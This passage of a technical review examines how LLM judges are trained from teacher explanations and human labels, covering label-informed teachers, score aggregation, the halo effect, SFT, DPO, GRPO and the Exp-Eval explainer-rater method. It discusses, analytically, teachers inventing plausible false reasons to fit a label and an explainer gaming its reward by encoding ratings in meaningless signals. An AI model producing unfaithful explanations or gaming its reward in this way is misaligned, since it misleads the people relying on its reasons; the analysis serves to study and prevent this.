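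The wording of a dimension also matters, because a teacher that gets only the word "coherence" may well write about grammar. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines coherence as the quality of all the sentences taken together and fluency as the quality of individual sentences. It changed texts to damage one aspect at a time and showed that judges confuse such criteria.

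### Judging with or without the human label

Once the dimensions are fixed, developers have to decide whether to give the teacher the label, which is the winning answer or the score an answer got, when it writes the explanation. A label-blind teacher judges the answers itself, while a label-informed teacher has to justify the result it is given.

Liu and Wang had the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score the two answers in each pair separately, without seeing the labels. They kept a pair only if the answer with the better label also got the higher score, and 30,310 of 41,388 pairs (73%) passed. In about 20% of all pairs, the teacher gave the higher score to the answer with the worse label. The other rejected pairs were ties or invalid outputs. The pairs came from several public datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a model, so some of these disagreements were with another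 model rather than with people.

A teacher that doesn't see the human label can reach a wrong verdict and explain it persuasively. The filter removes these explanations whenever the label is right, but it also keeps the student from training on any pair where the label contradicts the teacher's verdict. Those pairs might have taught the student the most about how people differ from the teacher. The filter also checks only which answer scored higher overall, so a correct verdict with bad reasons can pass.

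Wang and colleagues told their teacher the answer with a line in the prompt that begins "Hint: human preference is". They had a good reason, since even Gemini 3 Pro matched human preferences on only 74% of text-to-image pairs in one benchmark. They describe the method as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(\ell \mid x, z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x, \ell)\,\|\,P(z \mid x)\right),$$

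where $x$ is the request and the two images, $\ell$ is the human label, $z$ is the explanation, $q$ is the teacher, which sees the label, and $P$ is the student, which does not. The first term is high when the explanation makes the label easy to predict. The second term subtracts a penalty for the distance between the teacher's explanations and those the student would write without the label.

The second term should penalize invented reasons, because a student that hasn't seen the label can't predict them. In practice, though, training changes only the student, so it reduces the penalty by making the student imitate the teacher's explanations, including any invented ones.

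The first term corresponds to a filter in which the teacher rereads its explanation without the hint and must pick the labeled winner. About 72% of explanations passed. The filter catches explanations that don't support the label, but it is less likely to catch a false reason that clearly supports it. For example, if the human rater preferred Summary B, the teacher could give the legitimate reason that completeness mattered more than the vote count. It could also give the false reason that Summary A exaggerates the length of the closure, which points to the same winner.

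The trained student matched human preferences on 64.2% of text-to-image pairs in one benchmark and 80.1% of image-editing pairs in another. A student trained on the same amount of data from the same teacher, but without this procedure, scored 57.4% and 62.8%. Wang and colleagues credit the structured explanations for the difference. But only the better student's training data contained human labels, which could explain much of the gap even if the explanations were no better. The comparison student is also a weak baseline, because the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.4% on the text-to-image pairs without this training.

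*JPO* (2026), a study of predicting criminal judgments, found that a teacher that saw the court's decision wrote "backward, label-first explanations". When the prompt required the teacher to reason forward, the student trained on its explanations predicted sentences better, and the student's outputs changed more consistently when the facts of a case changed.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its teachers explained how persuasive an image was, once with the label and once without, and the two explanations had an average semantic similarity of about 92%. However, the comparison kept only cases where the teacher reached the right label by itself. The teacher has the least need to invent anything in those cases, so the result provides little evidence about the harder ones.

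Several methods keep the label but reduce the pressure to invent a reason:

- The code-judging teacher in *AutoRefine* (2026) can skip an example if the label makes no sense given what the judge will see. It can also correct the label, but did so for only 2 of 512 code changes.
- *OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains critics of software agents, builds its wrong actions around specific errors and tells the teacher what went wrong, so the teacher doesn't have to guess the cause.
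- *SpeechCritic* (2026) uses about 300 human comparisons to estimate how likely people are to prefer each recording. These probabilities then guide a model that writes more than 10,000 verdicts with rationales. A probability near one half lets the model call a tie instead of defending a winner.

If people will read the explanations, a label-blind teacher with a filter seems safer, because it at least writes its reasons without seeing the labels. Showing the teacher the labels gives it more information but risks invented reasons, which may do less harm and could be worth the risk if only the student's verdicts matter.

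### From dimension scores to a verdict

In the worked example, the average score is 3.67 for Summary A and 4.00 for Summary B, but the verdict is Summary A. This isn't necessarily a mistake. An average counts a point of coverage the same as a point of accuracy, and the explanation gives a reason not to. With a weight of $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for coverage, A wins if

$$5w_a + 2w_c > 3w_a + 5w_c,$$

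which means that accuracy must count more than 1.5 times as much as coverage. Coherence drops out because the two summaries have the same score.

Developers can set the weights themselves or fit them to human ratings. Fitted weights reflect what the raters cared about or were asked to assess. For example, weights fitted to the accuracy ratings in the Apple study should favor Summary A. That study's second model, which turns explanations into ratings, isn't limited to fixed weights.

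Liu and Wang combine scores with a strict order of priority. They divide criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets (1) or fails (0), and principles, which get a score from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and has an average score of $\bar{p}$ on the principles, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}.$$

The second part is always below 1, so no score on the principles can make up for a broken hard rule. If "states nothing false" is the only hard rule and coverage is the only principle, with 40 for A and 100 for B, then A, which meets the rule, gets 1 + 40/101, or 1.40, and B, which doesn't, gets 100/101, or 0.99. If "mentions the cost" were also a hard rule, each summary would meet one rule, and B would win on coverage. The result depends heavily on what counts as a hard rule, and in their data the teacher classified 56% of all criteria as hard rules.

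The last option is to let the judge decide freely after writing about each dimension. This allows for cases that no formula anticipates, such as an error in the most important sentence. But the reader can't see how much each dimension counted, and a verdict that goes against the scores could be inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often score one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison, although leading models do this less. The verdict in the worked example at least includes a reason for putting accuracy first. If a verdict contradicts the scores and includes no such reason, the example is worth checking by hand.

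In practice, averages can also be too close together to separate two answers reliably. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. Preferred answers often scored above 8, and rejected answers scored only slightly lower. If every dimension gets an 8 or a 9, one point on a minor dimension can decide the winner.

### The halo effect

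Separate scores are useful only if they carry separate information. The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences their score on every dimension. A judge that noticed the wrong vote count in Summary B might give it a 2 for accuracy, and then a 2 for coherence and coverage as well. In the extreme case, every dimension gets the same score and the explanation repeats a single verdict three times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that psychologists have known of the effect in human raters since at least 1920.

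Someone who writes well often does well on several dimensions, so similar scores don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore estimated each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each dimension's difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining errors were correlated across dimensions. The raw correlations between dimension scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the twelve judges. After the adjustment, the average correlation was 0.26.

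The study leaves open whether this halo is worse in judges than in people. On two sets of English essays that judges and trained people scored on the same dimensions, the judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The human raters' values were higher, at 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. But their values fell to between 0 and 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted without the judges, so the size of the halo depends a lot on how it is estimated.

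Scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges, with a reduction in five of them. It also costs more, because the judge has to read the article again for each dimension. Three separate calls cost 2.25 times as much as one combined call if the prompt is 1,000 tokens, the explanation for each dimension is 50 tokens, and output tokens are four times the price of input tokens. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a teacher that writes its explanations only once.

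### Whether the reasons are correct

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) checks whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict by having GPT-4o compare the two without judging the code itself. This catches cases where the judge rejects a program while arguing that it is correct.

A consistent explanation can still support a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators read judges' rationales and tried to work out the verdict from them. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the annotators recovered that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. Written reasons also may not reflect everything the model has computed. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found that judges' verdicts matched human labels 46% of the time on one adversarial benchmark, while a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 85%.

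To test a judge's reasons, researchers need to know what the right reason is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, therefore planted the errors. They used GPT-4o to write a flawed version of the known answer to each of 2,092 questions, with an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges then chose between the correct and flawed answers and wrote a rationale of two to four sentences.

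Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether the rationales for 100 correct verdicts from each judge named the planted error. General praise for the better answer did not count, nor did naming a different fault. Of the 700 rationales, 622 (89%) passed. A person then reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the passes, changing 10 of the failures to passes and agreeing with every pass reviewed. If the remaining passes were also right, 68 correct verdicts, or about one in ten, lacked the correct reason. The reviewer could see the model's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

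Six of the ten rationales the model wrongly failed were about missing qualifications, probably because it is harder to tell whether a rationale has identified something missing. Omissions can be difficult for the judges too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 97% of all comparisons but only 86% of those with an omission, the kind of fault Summary A has.

The test used one short rationale for each verdict, so it doesn't show how often comments on individual dimensions are correct. A judge that points out the incorrect vote count in Summary B would pass even if its comments on coherence and coverage were wrong.

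Kong and colleagues come closer to testing individual dimensions, because they use a separate judge for each of three criteria that every Netflix message must meet. Each judge returns pass or fail with a reason. Their test set had about 900 messages, and human raters wrote a reason for every fail. When a judge and a human both failed a message, another model compared their reasons. The reasoning agreement rate is

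$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{\text{messages that both fail for the same reason}}{\text{messages that the human fails}}.$$

If people reject 100 messages, and the judge rejects 80 of those but gives the same reason they did for only 60, it catches 80% of the bad messages but its reasoning agreement is 60%. At Netflix, the system sends the judge's reason to the model that wrote the message, as an instruction for the next draft, so a correct rejection with the wrong reason would lead that model to fix the wrong thing.

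Trained raters checked 300 pairs of reasons, and the comparing model's decisions matched theirs 98.6% of the time. This strongly supports the measure, although deciding whether two reasons match is much easier than judging a message. Kong and colleagues report how much reasoning agreement improved over the original rubrics but not the agreement rate itself, so the study doesn't show how often the judges' reasons were right.

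Kong and colleagues show that mismatched reasons are useful for improving a judge. They had a model rewrite each judge's rubric after seeing the judge's errors. In one version, the model saw only wrong verdicts. In the other, it also saw correct rejections made for the wrong reason. On two of the three criteria, the rubric written with the reasons improved the detection of bad messages more, though on one of them it also led the judge to reject more good messages. On the third, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum, and the two versions did about equally well.

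## Training one model to write the explanation and then the verdict

The most direct way to train a student on a teacher's explanations is to join each explanation and its verdict into one target text. For the two summaries of the bridge story, the student learns to comment on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and then to write "A". If the prompt is $x$, the explanation has $n$ tokens $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and the verdict is $v$, the loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is

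$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(e_t \mid x, e_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi(v \mid x, e).$$

The training loss has two parts, one for the explanation and one for the verdict. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss of its judge, Con-J, in the same way. Every token has the same weight, so a long explanation easily contributes more to the loss than the verdict does.

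### One token among hundreds

An explanation like the one for the bridge summaries has about 150 tokens, so the verdict is one token in 151, or 0.7% of the output. Many judges write much longer explanations. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 102 judgments totaling 104,046 tokens, or about 1,020 tokens each. A one-token verdict is about 0.1% of a judgment that long.

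Tokens that are hard to predict contribute more to the loss, but this raises the verdict's share only a little. A student that is undecided between A and B gives each a probability of 0.5, so the verdict contributes −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the student gives each of the explanation's 150 tokens a probability of 0.7, each token contributes 0.357 and the whole explanation contributes 53.5. The verdict is then 1.3% of the total loss.

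Even that estimate is too high, because the student usually assigns one answer a much higher probability by the time it reaches the verdict. Anyone could guess "A" from the preceding criticism that Summary B misreports the council's decision, without reading either summary. If the student gives "A" a probability of 0.99, the verdict's share falls to 0.02%.

During training, the student predicts the verdict from an explanation the teacher wrote, but in use it has to write the explanation itself. A low loss on the verdict therefore shows that the student can get from the teacher's explanation to its verdict, but not that it would have spotted an error such as a wrong vote count on its own. Most of the judging happens in a few words of the explanation, such as "unanimous" or the accuracy score of 3, and supervised fine-tuning gives those words no more weight than any others.

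### Giving the verdict more weight

One remedy is to average the loss over the explanation and put a separate weight on the verdict:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(e_t \mid x, e_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(v \mid x, e).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the verdict counts as much as the whole explanation. But the verdict still comes after the teacher's explanation, so a heavier weight mostly trains the student to match its verdict to that explanation. This would reduce contradictions between the two, but might do little else.

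A separate loss on verdict-only examples avoids this problem. The prompt asks for the verdict alone, so the student has to reach "A" from the two summaries without the teacher's help. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train SFR-Judge, a family of judges from Salesforce. Of the 680,000 training examples, 70% had an explanation and a verdict, and 15% had only a verdict. In the other 15%, the model had to reconstruct the answers from a judgment of them.

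Removing the verdict-only examples from training lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on seven pairwise benchmarks from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge wrote explanations during the test. Removing the reconstruction task, which was just as large, lowered it by only 0.6 points, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the drop. On single scores, leaving out the verdict-only examples made no difference. The judge in *Atla Selene Mini* was trained the same way, but with a larger share of verdict-only examples (30%).

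### Preference pairs from sampled judgments

Preference optimization (DPO) offers another way to make the verdict count. The developer samples several judgments of the same two summaries, checks each verdict against the human label, and pairs a judgment that got it right with one that got it wrong. If $j^+$ is the right judgment and $j^-$ the wrong one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(j^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(j^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^- \mid x)}\right),$$

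where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy.

Ye and colleagues explain why the contrast matters with two judgments: "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2", and the same sentence with the numbers swapped. Each is correct for some pairs of answers. A student trained by SFT can lower its loss by learning the shared wording without learning when to write 1 or 2. In DPO, wording that appears in both judgments largely cancels out, so the update mainly changes the probabilities of the words that differ. Less cancels out when the two explanations share little wording.

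Sampling doesn't always produce both a right judgment to prefer and a wrong one to reject. If a model is right 95% of the time on an easy comparison, all eight of its samples will be right about two times in three. Ye and colleagues therefore added two samples to the eight ordinary ones, giving the model a correct hint about which answer to prefer for one and an incorrect hint for the other. Training without the hinted pairs lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing and from 85.0% to 77.4% on math. The hints have the same weakness as showing a teacher model the label.

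Some of the chosen judgments will also have reached the right verdict by luck, since a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Lucky guesses are less likely on a 1-to-5 scale, and developers can also require a clear gap between the chosen and rejected scores. In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) got their best results with a minimum gap of two points. When the minimum was one point, the correlation with human scores was 0.46 instead of 0.52. They also tried choosing judgments by majority vote, or by having the model rate its own judgments, but neither worked as well overall as using the labels.

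The table compares three judges trained on preference pairs, the first from October 2024 and the other two from 2025. All three use base models that are now several generations old, so their gains are more informative than their final scores.

| Judge | Base model | Training data | Agreement with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rationalizing Evaluator (Trivedi and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT on two public collections, then pairs from 5,000 inputs and another 500 | Correlation with human scores: 0.39 to 0.52 |
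| Con-J (Ye and colleagues) | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | About 120,000 human preferences for creative writing, 50,000 for math and 50,000 for code | Accuracy: 53.6% to 72.4% (writing), 63.4% to 85.0% (math), 61.7% to 70.1% (code) |
| Selene Mini (*Atla Selene Mini*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets | Accuracy: 64% to 74% (medical), 66.4% to 71.7% (finance) |

Most of the Self-Rationalizing Evaluator's gain in agreement with people came from SFT, which raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49 before any training on preference pairs. Con-J gained only 1 to 2 points of accuracy from SFT alone, and most of its improvement came from training that contrasted correct judgments with wrong ones. The source of the training text probably explains the difference. The Self-Rationalizing Evaluator began by imitating feedback from GPT-4, while Con-J imitated its own samples, which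 contained little that it couldn't already write.

GPT-4 also wrote the Feedback Collection's scores, which served as labels for the Self-Rationalizing Evaluator's pointwise training. On one benchmark, that judge's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with GPT-4's scores and 0.52 with people's scores. Con-J's labels were human preferences, which one annotator gave and another checked.

Unlike the other two, Selene Mini wasn't trained on its own samples. Atla used one model to write critiques supporting both correct and wrong verdicts, and those supporting wrong verdicts became the rejected texts. Of the critiques for wrong verdicts, 23.7% didn't match the verdict they were meant to support, compared with 0.8% of those for correct verdicts. Atla removed the mismatched critiques for correct verdicts, and the finished judge's critiques contradicted its verdicts in only about 0.1% of cases.

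Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate Con-J's explanations of math answers at six points during training. The explanations became more accurate over time but supported the verdict less consistently. The drop in consistency makes sense if training rewarded correct verdicts but not explanations that matched them. When an explanation fitted its verdict poorly, the verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall, so a mismatch is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

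### Explanation first, verdict first, or verdict only

A student can also learn the two parts in reverse order. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(v \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(e_t \mid x, v, e_{<t}).$$

When the student writes the verdict first, the verdict depends only on the summaries, so its loss fairly measures whether the student can judge them. A user who needs only the verdict can stop generation after one token. But the student can't reason in writing before it decides, and its explanation defends a decision it has already made. The explanations can improve the verdict only indirectly, by changing the student's weights during training.

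When the explanation comes first, the judge can reason before giving a verdict, but it may reach its output limit before it gets there. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a paper on an Indian-language model, reports that its developers' judge fell from 88.3 to 83.7 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, when they limited its output to 4,096 tokens. Some outputs never reached the verdict. A student trained on 150-token explanations should rarely have this problem, but it is still worth counting missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.

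A third option is to train on explanations and then ask for only the verdict. The student keeps whatever it learned from the explanations without having to write them. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on all three sizes of SFR-Judge, which had seen verdict-only prompts in training. For the 8-billion-parameter version, dropping the explanation lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.9 points and the yes-or-no classification result by 0.4 points. The average correlation on single scores fell much more, from 0.68 to 0.58. The 70-billion-parameter version showed nearly the same pattern.

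They suggest this is because a pair gives the judge something to compare, while a single answer needs more thought. People also find single ratings harder. But four of the six sets of target scores in that average came from GPT-4 and only two from people, so much of the drop could be in agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

Trivedi and colleagues report the human scores separately. When they asked their finished judge for a score without an explanation, its correlation with people fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Its accuracy on the mainly pairwise RewardBench fell from 76% to 74%. (Their text says that without explanations this judge did much worse than the version trained only with SFT. Their own table contradicts this: the two had the same correlation with people, and the finished judge was 5 points better on RewardBench.)

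A judge trained this way can probably skip its explanation with little loss when choosing between two summaries, but the explanation seems worth the extra tokens when scoring a single summary.

### The label as a reward

Reinforcement learning uses the label even more directly. The judge writes an explanation and a verdict, and the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and the update subtracts the group's average from each reward. If six of eight judgments are right, the average is 0.75, so each right judgment gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The update then makes every token of a judgment more likely if its number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

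The reward depends only on the verdict, so the length of the explanation no longer dilutes the verdict's effect on training. The student also practices on its own explanations, which it will have to rely on later, instead of the teacher's. J1, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, all well-known judges from 2025, were rewarded for reaching the labeled verdict. Hong and colleagues describe this as the dominant approach to training judges.

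They also describe its main weakness, which is that it gives the same reward to judgments that go wrong in different places. Suppose the human label favors Summary A because Summary B gets the vote count wrong. One judgment misses the error and chooses B for its coverage. Another notices the error but decides that coverage matters more, and also chooses B. Both get a reward of 0. Hong and colleagues say this matters more for questions of taste, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge picks, than for math and code, where correctness is clearly what counts.

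Their alternative, from September 2026, uses the sentence or two that annotators often write to explain a preference. The student first writes a judgment without seeing the annotator's reason $z$. The same model then goes through that judgment again with $z$ in its prompt and gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards these:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big),$$

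where $s_t$ is the text so far, $T$ is the number of tokens, and KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The model is its own teacher, with the annotator's reason as its only advantage.

This focuses much of the training on how the judge chooses its criteria. Words that name or define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss. In one example, a judge comparing stories was 83% likely to name originality as a criterion. When the model was given the annotator's reason, which stressed verifiable facts, the probability spread to words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

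In other places, the reason made the model more certain of one particular word. Hong and colleagues suspected that training on such places leads the student to memorize wording, so they left the most extreme ones out of the loss. The resulting judges did better on an unfamiliar benchmark than judges trained on every token. This supports leaving them out, though less memorization is only one possible explanation for the improvement.

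The new judges beat judges trained by reinforcement learning by 2 to 9 percentage points on the subjective categories tested, and the two were close on the objective ones. The new judges also differed in two ways, since they learned from annotators' reasons and got feedback on every token, and either difference could account for the gain. Still, it may be worthwhile for anyone collecting human labels to get a sentence of explanation from each rater, even if no user ever reads it.

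A label used as a reward can come from a model instead of a person. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, two models wrote answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and a third model chose the better one in 98,327 pairs. The developers acknowledge that they haven't compared the judge's choices with the preferences of people who speak these languages.

### Whether the explanations are needed

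Two 2026 studies trained small judges on human labels without explanations, and both judges agreed with people more than much larger models did.

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to score answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. The dataset was small, with 97 questions and seven answers to each, and annotators scored every answer twice on six dimensions. The model learned to output only six numbers, so the training loss was computed only on the scores. Its Krippendorff's alpha with the human scores was 0.577, compared with 0.246 for GPT-5-mini, the best proprietary model, without fine-tuning. The difference is 0.33, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.23.

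The true gain may be smaller. Wang and Lee enlarged their dataset by rewording and rearranging the prompts before dividing it into training and test sets, so different versions of the same answer could have ended up in both. Without the extra versions, the best alpha was 0.438, which is still well above GPT-5-mini's and is probably the safer figure to rely on.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. Annotators compared two placements on six questions, such as which read more naturally, and could call a tie. The team trained Qwen3-8B with DPO, using the annotator's choice as the chosen text and the other two options as rejected texts. When the ads had no "sponsored" label, the trained judge matched people on 55.8% of the questions, up from 36.5% before training. The best of eight frontier models, GPT-5.4, matched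 them on 50.3%. With the label, the trained judge scored 50.5% and the best frontier model 48.1%.

In the first case, training mainly corrected a bias against the version shown first. Where people preferred that version, Qwen3-8B agreed with them only 12% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. Its lead over GPT-5.4 came from ties. It recognized 52.5% of the ties that people had called, while GPT-5.4 recognized 3.3%. GPT-5.4 was slightly better on questions where people had picked a winner. The reported figures imply that about 17% of the human labels were ties, so the difference on ties gave Qwen3-8B about 8 points, more than its entire lead. Labels can teach a student habits like this very efficiently, while a teacher's explanations might not teach them at all.

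Neither study tested whether explanations would have helped, because neither included a student trained on the same labels with explanations. Both compared a trained small model with large models not trained for the task, so the labels, the training and the model all changed together. The frontier models in *LLMAdBench* also had little chance to benefit from reasoning, because their prompt required them to make each choice without step-by-step analysis and then give a reason of fewer than 15 words.

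Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did vary the explanations separately in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with only the correct answers and once with a GPT-3.5 explanation before each answer. Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four math tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The benefit was greatest on tasks where the model did poorly without explanations. The team also examined cases where only the model trained with explanations went wrong. In these, it had usually reasoned badly or missed the point. Nearly a quarter of its explanations just repeated the question.

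To find the cause, they replaced the explanations with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, and they concluded that the content of the explanations had caused the drop. But the test doesn't rule out dilution of the training signal as part of the cause. A model quickly learns to predict filler, which then adds almost nothing to the loss, so filler doesn't compete with the answer for training signal as a real explanation does.

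None of the 18 tasks involved judging another model's output. Judging resembles the tasks where performance fell in that the output is a choice from a short list. But checking a summary against an article takes more work than naming the topic of a news story.

Trivedi and colleagues used SFT to train one judge on scores alone and another on explanations and scores. Adding explanations raised the correlation with human scores from 0.47 to 0.49 but lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 72% to 69%. The finished judge, trained with DPO, beat both. But the team didn't report a judge trained with DPO on scores alone, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

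Ye and colleagues trained Con-J to judge math answers with and without explanations, and the two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They suggest that the judge's explanations had little to add because the answers already contained worked steps. Explanations may add more when the judge is rating summaries.

The difference between judges trained with and without explanations appeared when the researchers corrupted the training data, for example by making the preferred answers longer, which can teach a judge that longer is better. At the highest level of corruption, when the better answer in the test was the shorter one, the judge trained with explanations was right 58.7% of the time and the one trained without them 47.1%. Human labels often contain shortcuts like this, and developers don't always know about them. Protection against these shortcuts may be a better reason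 to train on explanations than higher average accuracy.

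## Training a separate explainer and rater

When a student writes its explanation and verdict as one text, the explanation makes up nearly all of the training loss. Ghari and colleagues' method, Exp-Eval, avoids this by using two separate models. An explainer comments on each dimension of an answer, and a rater reads the comments and predicts the score a person would give.

### The five training steps

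For text, the training data combined three collections of human ratings: the accuracy of summaries, people's success in provoking an AI assistant into harmful replies, and readers' opinions of books on the website Goodreads. There were about 70,000 examples. The training had five steps:

1. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, comments on each example under a few criteria and adds a score from 0 to 1 for each. It apparently doesn't see the human rating.
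2. The rater learns by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to output the human rating, given the article, the summary and the teacher's explanation.
3. The explainer learns by SFT to write the teacher's explanation from the article and summary alone.
4. The explainer then writes its own explanations and gets a higher reward for those that make the human rating more probable to the rater. The updates use GRPO.
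5. A new rater adapter trains on the explainer's texts, because in use the rater never sees the teacher's.

The rater also learns from the human ratings how much weight to give each comment. If the people who rated accuracy ignored missing facts, the rater can learn to ignore the comments on coverage.

### The reward in numbers

If $x$ is the article, $y$ the summary, $e$ the explanation and $r$ the human rating, the reward for the explanation is

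$$R(e) = \log \pi_{\text{rater}}(r \mid x, y, e).$$

Summary B of the bridge story wrongly calls the vote unanimous. The summary ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose instructions assign an accuracy score of 4 out of 7 to a summary with at least one substantial statement that contradicts the source. Suppose a person gave Summary B a 4, and the explainer writes two explanations. The first notes that two council members voted against the closure, and the rater then gives a 4 a probability of 0.50. The second praises the summary's coverage without mentioning the vote, and the rater gives a 4 a probability of only 0.10.

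The rewards are log 0.50 = −0.69 and log 0.10 = −2.30. Their average is −1.50, so the update makes the first explanation more likely and the second less likely.

In the experiments, Ghari and colleagues passed the log-probability through a sigmoid function to keep the reward within fixed limits. For a probability $p$, this simplifies to

$$\sigma(\log p) = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

The two rewards become 0.33 and 0.09, and the highest possible reward is 0.5. This reward behaves more like the probability than like its logarithm. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the logarithm but only 0.009 to the reward. According to *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), a reward equal to the probability produces no learning if the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer. This is probably a minor problem here, because the rater has already learned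 how people use the scale. Dividing by the spread of the rewards, as the original GRPO does, would also enlarge small differences.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. If the explainer invented a mistake about the length of the closure, a 4 might become just as probable. In the worst case, the explanation could become a code for the rating. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes this failure in systems where one model selects words from a text and another predicts a label from them. The two models can end up using a meaningless signal, such as selecting a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reviews several later attempts to prevent this.

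Exp-Eval is less exposed to this problem because the rater stays fixed while the explainer learns from it, so the two can't develop a code together. But the explanations also contain scores, which the rater has already learned to use. The explainer could learn to write whichever accuracy score makes the rater likely to predict the human rating, regardless of the comment beside it. Comparing the scores with the comments before and after the reward step would reveal this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

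### What the theorem guarantees

Ghari and colleagues justify the reward with a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \le -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi) + \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(r \mid x, y)].$$

Here $p$ describes how people rate answers, and $\pi$ describes how the judge rates them, averaged over the explanations it might write. The KL divergence is zero when the two match. The last term depends only on how much people's ratings vary, so training can't change it. The paper concludes that maximizing the reward pushes the judge's ratings toward the human distribution.

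But the theorem only sets a ceiling on the reward, which can rise towards the ceiling even while the ceiling falls. Suppose everyone gives Summary B a 4, and the explainer is equally likely to write either of two explanations. The rater assigns a 4 a probability of 0.9 with one explanation and 0.1 with the other, so the judge gives a 4 half the time overall. The average reward is −1.20, and the ceiling is log 0.5, or −0.69.

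Now suppose that after training, both explanations lead to a probability of 0.4. The average reward has risen to −0.92, but the judge gives the correct rating only 40% of the time. The KL divergence has grown from 0.69 to 0.92. (The sigmoid version of the reward also rises, though only from 0.282 to 0.286.)

The theorem does guarantee an improvement once the average reward passes the old ceiling, which is −0.69 in this example. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same inequality to train models to reason in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. They note that the gap between the reward and its ceiling closes when every line of reasoning gives the right answer the same probability. They also narrow the gap by averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm, which generally improved their results. Exp-Eval's reward instead scores each explanation separately.

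Even a lower KL divergence on the training data wouldn't guarantee that the method ranks new answers better, so the evidence for it has to come from its experiments.

### Results on four tasks

Gemma-2-9B was the student for the three text tasks. For summarization, it trained on summaries of Reddit posts and was tested on summaries of news articles. For safety, it predicted how successful an attack on an AI assistant had been. For books, it read a description of a user's tastes and a description of a book, then predicted the user's rating. None of the 1,912 test pairs included a user or book from the training data. A fourth task used 10,320 AI-generated images that people had rated for quality, with Gemma-3-4B as the student and Qwen-3-VL-32B as the teacher.

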